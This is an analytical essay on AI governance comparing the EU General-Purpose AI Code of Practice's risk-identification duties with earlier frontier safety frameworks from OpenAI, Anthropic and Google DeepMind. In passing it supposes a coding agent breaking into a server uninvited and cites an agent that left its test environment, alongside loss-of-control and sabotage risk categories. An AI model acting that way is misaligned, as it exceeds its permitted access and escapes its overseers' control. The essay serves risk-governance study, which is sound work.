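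The GPT-4o tests are another example of a developer doing work it had not promised. OpenAI had more than 100 people looking for new risks in 2024, but a reader of its 2025 score would conclude that it had hardly looked. The score is still informative because it shows that OpenAI's framework did not commit the company to repeating the exercise for its next model.

The standard is also deliberately high. SaferAI adapted its criteria from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power, which have had decades to learn from accidents. Stelling and colleagues call it an aspirational benchmark and accept that low scores may be natural in such a young field. A score of 16% therefore does not mean that a company met 16% of reasonable expectations for 2024. The scores are more useful for comparing companies and finding practices that nobody has adopted.

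Even comparisons between developers need some care. SaferAI puts Meta (21% overall) just above Google DeepMind (20%), while AI Lab Watch, a website that rates developers on a wider range of evidence, gives Google DeepMind 20% and Meta 5%. SaferAI also disclosed that it helped to write the framework of G42, which came third overall. Companies earn credit under the criteria for describing a process, whether or not the process is any good, so a developer could score well for naming its thresholds even if they were too high to catch a dangerous model in time.

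None of the scores measures compliance with the Code. Stelling and colleagues note that some of their criteria resemble its provisions, but they leave a detailed comparison to future work. Scores and compliance can differ sharply because SaferAI gives credit only for what a company puts in its public framework, while the Code lets a signatory describe its search for risks in a confidential Model Report. A signatory could therefore carry out an excellent search, report it fully to the AI Office and still score close to zero.

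## Which identification duties are new?

Of the nine identification duties, one restates what developers were already doing by the end of 2024, five strengthen earlier practice, and three are new. This classification is based only on the work a provider has to do, since all nine duties now have regulatory backing.

The third column counts documents, so Anthropic's two policies count separately.

| Duty | Closest precedent by the end of 2024 | Early frameworks that had it (of six) | Carried out? | What the Code adds | Verdict |
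|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Compile a wide list of risks | OpenAI's promised search for "unknown unknowns" | None, though OpenAI's came near | No list or new category on record | Five types of risk to consider for every model | New |
| 2. Use model-independent information | Anthropic's use of experts, forecasters and research | Four, with weaker versions in the other two | Yes, at the larger developers | Examples of further methods, such as public surveys | Restated |
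| 3. Use information about the model and similar models | OpenAI's monitoring of misuse | One for its own products, none for other firms' accidents | For own products only | Near misses and similar models | Strengthened (other firms' accidents: new) |
| 4. Take official communications into account | Joint tests by the UK and US institutes | None | No record | A channel for official warnings | New |
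| 5. Analyse each risk's nature and sources | Google DeepMind's study of paths to harm | Four, in part | In part | The model's tendencies and setting | Strengthened |
| 6. Decide which risks are systemic | Each developer's choice of risk domains | Six, but none from a published list | Yes, mostly for unpublished reasons | A legal test, repeated for each model | Strengthened |
| 7. Treat four risks as identified | OpenAI's four categories | At least in part: CBRN six, loss of control six, cyber five, manipulation one | Mostly | No freedom to drop one | Strengthened |
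| 8. Develop scenarios for each risk | Anthropic's mapping rule of October 2024 | One in full, three in outline | Barely, as the rule was so recent | Every identified risk | Strengthened |
| 9. Report to the AI Office and keep records | Internal reports to company boards | None to a regulator, two to boards | Test results published, internal reports unseen | An account of the search, for a regulator | New |

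The duty to use outside evidence is the closest to ordinary practice, although developers mostly used such evidence to test risks they had already chosen. The Code lists methods only as examples, so a provider that drew on as wide a range of sources as Anthropic did in 2024 would satisfy most of the duty.

The analysis of a risk's nature and sources has become broader. Google DeepMind worked backwards from a harm to the ability a model would need. A provider now also has to consider what the model tends to do and where it runs. For a coding agent, the provider should ask whether the agent could break into a server, but also whether it might do so uninvited and whether it has internet access.

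On the Code's fixed list of risks, CBRN, cyber offence and loss of control mostly restate what developers' threat models of 2023 and 2024 already covered. Harmful manipulation is newer as a duty, because only OpenAI had included it and OpenAI was free to drop it.

### A wide list before a short one

No early developer is known to have listed a wide range of possible harms and then chosen its risk domains from that list. But OpenAI's system cards covered discrimination, privacy, self-harm and much else, and more than 100 outsiders looked for new risks in GPT-4o. One could fairly argue that the duty to compile a list only strengthens what OpenAI was already doing.

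However, that work had no visible influence on which risks entered OpenAI's framework. The company had one process for finding problems in a product and another for deciding which dangers could stop a release. The Code also provides for product testing separately. Measure 3.2 requires model evaluations to include open-ended testing for unexpected behaviour, and the GPT-4o exercise is a good precedent for that. Testers can report only what a model does during testing, so they are unlikely to come across concentration of power, a risk that a provider can list just by thinking about it. The verdict is still narrow, and it would change to "strengthened" if a developer published a wide list of risks it had used before 2025.

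Later frameworks suggest that the step was unfamiliar. In 2024, Google DeepMind started from four domains it had already chosen. When it announced a new version of its framework in September 2025, it said it was giving more detail on its risk assessments, which include "systematic risk identification" (Google DeepMind, 2025). Version 3.1, from April 2026, has a separate Risk Identification step before risk assessment and mitigation.

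If a developer had to add text to its framework to cover a duty, that duty was probably not settled practice. This inference is only moderately strong. The Code requires frameworks to describe these processes, so Google DeepMind may have been describing something it had always done. But Google DeepMind explained in 2024 how it set its thresholds, and it is odd that it left out an earlier step if that step was routine.

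OpenAI introduced a "holistic risk assessment" in April 2025, three months before the final Code. In it, OpenAI starts from frontier capabilities and asks whether they create a risk of severe harm. Signatories to the Code instead start from types of harm and ask whether their model could contribute to them. A developer that examines only a model's most advanced capabilities has little reason to consider harms that depend on how widely the model is used, such as bias in a mediocre model that many employers use.

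Every early developer already had to decide which risks count, and some of their tests resemble the legal one. Anthropic's 2023 policy covered only harm that would not have happened without the model, which is close to the legal test of whether a risk is specific to advanced capabilities. Anthropic and OpenAI both set a minimum scale of harm. The Code adds requirements to make this decision for each model and to consider whether the harm can spread along the value chain.

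People in the field evidently did not apply that last test, spread along the value chain, by habit. METR's template for a framework that fits the Code separates "risk enumeration" from "risk selection". In August 2025, METR gave advanced capabilities and large-scale impact as grounds for selecting a risk. It left out spread along the value chain, which the Act makes essential, but had added it by November. METR had been comparing developers' policies since 2024, so it would probably have included the test from the start if developers had commonly applied it.

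The effect of both duties depends on how strictly the Commission reads the word "specific". The chairs and vice-chairs who drafted the chapter suggested, in an accompanying statement reproduced in Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, that the Commission state clearly that the obligations apply only to risks specific to the frontier of capabilities. They wanted to keep the rules from applying to hundreds of models, but this reading would also exclude many societal harms at the selection stage.

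### Accidents at other companies

Before 2025, developers already learned from their own products, and OpenAI published reports on how people had misused its models. The Code's duty to use information about a model therefore mostly strengthens an existing practice. No early framework is known to have required a developer to reconsider its risks after an accident at another company, so that part of the duty is new.

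Before the Code, nobody obliged engineers to decide whether a rival's failure could also happen with their own model, or to record the answer, though they surely read about such failures. Under Commitment 9, signatories must also look for incidents in sources such as police and media reports, research papers and incident databases, so they should learn of some incidents without a rival's cooperation.

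This part of the duty is easy to overlook. METR's template lists three kinds of input to risk identification: model-independent information, data from monitoring and incident tracking, and information from regulators and research institutes. It does not mention similar models or near misses. A provider could still learn of a rival's accident from an incident database, which would count as model-independent information. But the database may record only that an agent left its test environment. A provider that has to compare similar models must ask whether its own agents could leave by the same route.

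### Warnings from officials

The duty to consider a particular risk because an official has raised it is new, since no early framework is known to have required this of its developer. Governments had already influenced developers by the end of 2024. Anthropic wrote that it had designed its policy partly in the spirit of emerging proposals in the UK, the EU and the US, but those proposals concerned how to write a safety policy.

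OpenAI's April 2025 changes to its risk assessment partly match what the Code requires. The assessment incorporates feedback from the US government and its partners "where appropriate", as well as relevant legal and policy mandates. Future of Life Institute includes these sources in its account of how OpenAI identifies risks. However, OpenAI decides for itself when such feedback is appropriate, whereas a signatory to the Code must take into account any relevant information that the AI Office communicates.

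This is the least demanding of the new duties, since a provider can consider a warning and reject it. It also has little effect unless the AI Office issues warnings. In their statement, the chairs and vice-chairs warned that it was "nobody's job" at the AI Office to scan the frontier of AI development, because the staff were few and always had urgent deadlines. They recommended a foresight unit and continuing guidance on how to comply as the technology changes.

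Unlike any provider, the AI Office receives Model Reports from all the signatories. If two companies described the same unexpected behaviour, it could alert the others without naming either. Developers in 2023 and 2024 had no comparable source.

### Scenarios for every identified risk

The scenario duty has a close precedent in Anthropic's mapping rule of October 2024, so it is not new. That rule was recent and unusual, though, so the duty was not yet common practice. The Code extends the requirement to every identified risk but specifies less about what the scenarios should contain.

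OpenAI's 2025 framework shows how much difference the extension can make. OpenAI maintains a threat model for each of its three tracked categories, and its Safety Advisory Group reviews and approves them. It is still developing threat models for its research categories, which include nuclear and radiological threats, and its framework sets no deadline for finishing them. The Code, however, requires appropriate scenarios for CBRN as a whole before OpenAI releases a model, and OpenAI would need a good reason to include no nuclear ones, such as the one-sentence reason in METR's template.

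Anthropic's policy has also changed since 2024. Version 3.1 of its Responsible Scaling Policy took effect in April 2026 and has since been replaced by later versions. In it, Anthropic promised regular Risk Reports that would specify the relevant threat models. For chemical or biological weapons that could do far more damage than COVID-19, it also promised to identify the most concerning pathways and share them with policymakers. Identifying these pathways comes close to describing a scenario's route to harm, but Anthropic promised to do so for only this one kind of threat.

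### A report to a regulator

The reporting duty seems new because none of the developers' 2023 and 2024 documents is known to have required an account of how the company had looked for risks. One could reasonably class the duty as strengthened instead, since OpenAI and Anthropic had already provided for internal reports and published test results.

The 2023 and 2024 threat models also had different readers. A company's board shares the company's interests, and the public cannot demand an answer, whereas the AI Office can ask follow-up questions and compare the replies with what other providers have said. Because the subject and the kind of reader are both new, the duty seems better described as new.

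The duty is also less specific than the Model Report's other requirements. A signatory must explain how it scored the model in each relevant evaluation and provide at least five random samples of inputs and outputs, but it need only describe the process it used to decide what to evaluate. An official could check a signatory's biology test in detail and still have only a paragraph on why the signatory tested for biological risks and not for attacks on the power grid.

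The best evidence about all nine duties should be in the Model Reports, which outsiders cannot read. If a provider has to publish a summary, the summary need only describe the assessment's results and the safeguards at a high level, not how the provider searched for risks. Outsiders therefore don't know how many risks a provider first listed, which ones it removed, or whether its scenarios name an attacker. A company that searched widely and found only the four specified risks could publish the same framework as one that never looked beyond those four.

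An outside commentary on the April 2026 update, *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, judges it an improvement overall, but finds the new governance section thin and says the framework still relies on internal judgement, with limited external accountability. This criticism may underrate what Google tells the AI Office, but the public cannot check.

Anthropic has promised to publish more than the Code requires. Under version 3.1 of its policy, each public Risk Report must include the criteria Anthropic used to choose which catastrophic risks to assess. Its 2024 policy listed the kinds of evidence behind the choice but gave no criteria. A list of rejected risks would be more useful, but outsiders can at least apply the criteria to a missing risk and ask why it did not meet them.

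Anthropic also promised to show some Risk Reports to independent reviewers with almost nothing removed. The reviewers would publish their opinion of the reasoning and the redactions. This review is compulsory only if a report covers a model that has crossed Anthropic's threshold for automating AI research and is so heavily redacted that readers cannot judge its conclusions. Still, it gives outsiders a way to learn whether a confidential analysis is any good without reading it.

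### Anthropic's two frameworks

In December 2025, Anthropic published a Frontier Compliance Framework for California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act and "other regulatory requirements", and kept the Responsible Scaling Policy as its voluntary framework. In version 3.1 of that policy, Anthropic explains that it did not want to expand the policy to cover every legal obligation, and would use separate documents where the law required more or something different.

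The announcement says that the compliance framework covers cyber offence, CBRN threats, sabotage by AI, and loss of control. It does not mention manipulation. A page on Anthropic's voluntary commitments adds harmful manipulation to the list. That page is probably more recent, because it describes the thresholds of the 2026 policy.

| Specified risk | Responsible Scaling Policy 3.1 | Frontier Compliance Framework |
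|---|---|---|
| CBRN | Thresholds for chemical and biological weapons only | Included in full |
| Cyber offence | No threshold | Included |
| Loss of control | Thresholds for sabotage and automated research | Included |
| Harmful manipulation | No threshold | Included, according to the later page |

The second column shows the risks Anthropic covered voluntarily, and the third shows those it covered when writing for regulators. The difference is good evidence that the fixed list goes beyond settled practice, even at the company with the longest history of such policies. For example, Anthropic's 2024 policy had a threshold for radiological and nuclear weapons, but its 2026 policy does not, so by then only the compliance framework treated them as a separate category.

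The Code is probably not the only cause, because Anthropic published the framework to meet a Californian deadline. European influence is most likely in the case of manipulation, which is one of the Code's four specified risks and which Anthropic did not mention when presenting its response to the Californian law. Legal caution may also partly explain the split. Anthropic notes that its own idea of a catastrophic risk differs from statutory definitions, and a company might use two documents for that reason alone. But a difference in definitions would not by itself explain why one document has no threshold for cyber offence.

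OpenAI similarly keeps its Frontier Governance Framework separate from its Preparedness Framework. So two of the developers with early frameworks have written separate documents for regulators, and both mention manipulation only in those documents.

### Where an early framework asked for more

In at least one respect, the Code requires less than an early framework did. Anthropic's 2024 mapping rule required the company to argue that it had missed no important threat model, or else strengthen its safeguards. Signatories to the Code must develop an appropriate number of scenarios but do not have to make that argument.

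Suppose a provider has studied how a novice might follow a model's written instructions for growing a virus, but has not considered a novice who photographs a failed experiment and asks the model what went wrong. Under Anthropic's rule, the company would have to show that the second route added little danger, or else strengthen its safeguards. Under the Code, the AI Office could object that the scenarios were not appropriate, but only if someone there noticed the gap. Both rules could lead to the same result, but Anthropic's gave the work to the developer, which knows the model best.

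Anthropic's rule worked better for finding a missing route to a biological attack than for finding a missing domain, and Anthropic itself judged whether its case was compelling. But the Code has no duty to defend the completeness of the analysis, and the drafters could have adopted Anthropic's with little change.

Anthropic also dropped the rule. Version 3.1 calls for the company to give its criteria and specify its threat models, but not to argue that the list is complete. It also uses the term "threat model" more loosely. In 2024, a threat model was a combination of actor, pathway, capability and harm. In one passage of the 2026 policy, Anthropic uses "threat models" as another name for catastrophic risks.

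OpenAI's 2023 framework was stricter than the Code on a smaller point, requiring anyone who proposed a new risk category to present the evidence for and against it. The Code requires signatories to justify the risks they identify but does not expressly require them to present the opposing case, which would be most useful when they are about to reject a risk.

Anthropic's 2024 commitment to publish key materials about its evaluations was also firmer than the Code's rule on publishing summaries. That rule applies only under certain conditions, and it exempts any model that qualifies as "similarly safe or safer" compared with an older one.

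### Nothing new, or everything new

Some might argue that none of these duties are new, because the drafters took them from what companies were already doing. The chairs and vice-chairs confirm that providers commented on several drafts. When Anthropic announced in July 2025 that it would sign the Code, it said the Code's approach to risk management aligned with its own policy, according to CADE's *Anthropic to sign EU’s General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. Five months later, Anthropic described much of its compliance framework as "an evolution of practices we've followed for years".

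*Mapping Industry Practices to the EU AI Act's GPAI Code of Practice* (Stelling, Yang and colleagues, 2025) gives a detailed comparison, collecting passages from leading companies' public documents that are relevant to each measure in the Code's third draft. The collection is useful to anyone who doubts that a company could carry out the Code's measures. But a relevant passage can describe a promise, or a practice much narrower than the measure. The comparison also concerns a draft and documents that were current in 2025, so it cannot show what was common at the end of 2024.

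The claim that the Code copied industry practice holds up much better for risk management as a whole than for risk identification. In its first study of these policies, in August 2024, METR found that all of them used capability thresholds, and the Code's risk tiers are clearly based on those. The policies had no comparable shared approach to searching for risks. If the drafters had simply copied the industry, they would have had little reason to restore manipulation to the list while OpenAI was removing it, or to leave out Anthropic's best rule.

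The opposite claim is that all the duties are new, because companies could withdraw their earlier promises, unlike a law. There are good examples of this. OpenAI dropped persuasion as a risk category, and Anthropic dropped its completeness rule. In its 2026 policy, Anthropic also turned its most ambitious safety measures into recommendations for the whole industry, saying it could not commit to following them unilaterally. It argued that if one developer paused while others went ahead, those with the weakest protections would set the pace. By December 2025, 20 companies had signed the Seoul pledge to publish a safety policy, and METR counted 12 that had done so.

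Anthropic itself made this argument in support of the Californian law, saying that the law prevents companies from quietly abandoning their commitments as models improve or competition grows.

Enforceability matters, but it doesn't make the content of the duties new. A company that already consults forecasters and virologists can meet the duty on outside evidence by continuing to do so, but one that has never compiled a list of risks must find people to do it and decide how they should select the risks. Calling both duties new would hide this difference, which is the one a compliance team most needs to know about.

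The claim also overstates how binding the Code is, since signing is voluntary and no ruling has yet established what counts as an inadequate search. CSET views the Code favourably but expects it to improve safety meaningfully only if providers adopt it widely.

The threat of enforcement probably matters most where a duty conflicts with a provider's interests. Providers need little pressure to read the scientific literature, but naming an extra risk is expensive, so they could easily neglect a purely voluntary duty to compile a wide list. They could also easily neglect a voluntary duty to tell a regulator what they decided to leave out.

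### A standard that moves with the industry

The verdicts come from comparing fixed texts, but the Code's requirements can change without an amendment. Samwald and colleagues write that "best practice" depends on what providers accept at the time, and Commitment 1 requires a signatory's framework to go beyond best practice to the "state of the art".

Suppose one provider starts attaching a table of rejected risks to its Model Report, with a reason for each rejection. If other providers come to accept this as the best way to document a search for risks, it becomes best practice, and a framework without it is no longer state of the art, even though the Code's text has not changed. Signatories have to assess their frameworks at least every 12 months once a model is on the market, so those without such a table have a regular occasion to add one.

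METR's template has a key that separates text derived from the Code or other law from all other text, including best practices. METR adds that Commitment 1 nevertheless requires developers to meet and exceed best practices. METR says it does not believe the template is state of the art. If METR is right, a provider could copy the whole template and still fall short of Commitment 1.

Companies were already borrowing from one another before the Code took effect. In its 2025 framework, OpenAI noted that its new Capability Reports parallel Anthropic's, and version 3.1 of Google DeepMind's framework cites documents from both companies.

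The standard can also fall if providers come to accept a short search that stops at the four specified risks. Outside research limits this, as does the duty to keep a justification whenever a signatory relies on a particular best practice or a more advanced method. Signatories must also read the Code in accordance with AI Office guidance, so the Office could state that a short search is not enough.

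Providers can copy each other's thresholds because they publish them, but they mostly don't publish how they identify risks. A good method may therefore stay inside one company's confidential report. The AI Office can see which method is best but cannot freely share the details. Unless it turns what it reads into general guidance, or providers share their methods with each other, they will probably come to accept the practice in their public frameworks, which describe risk identification only briefly.
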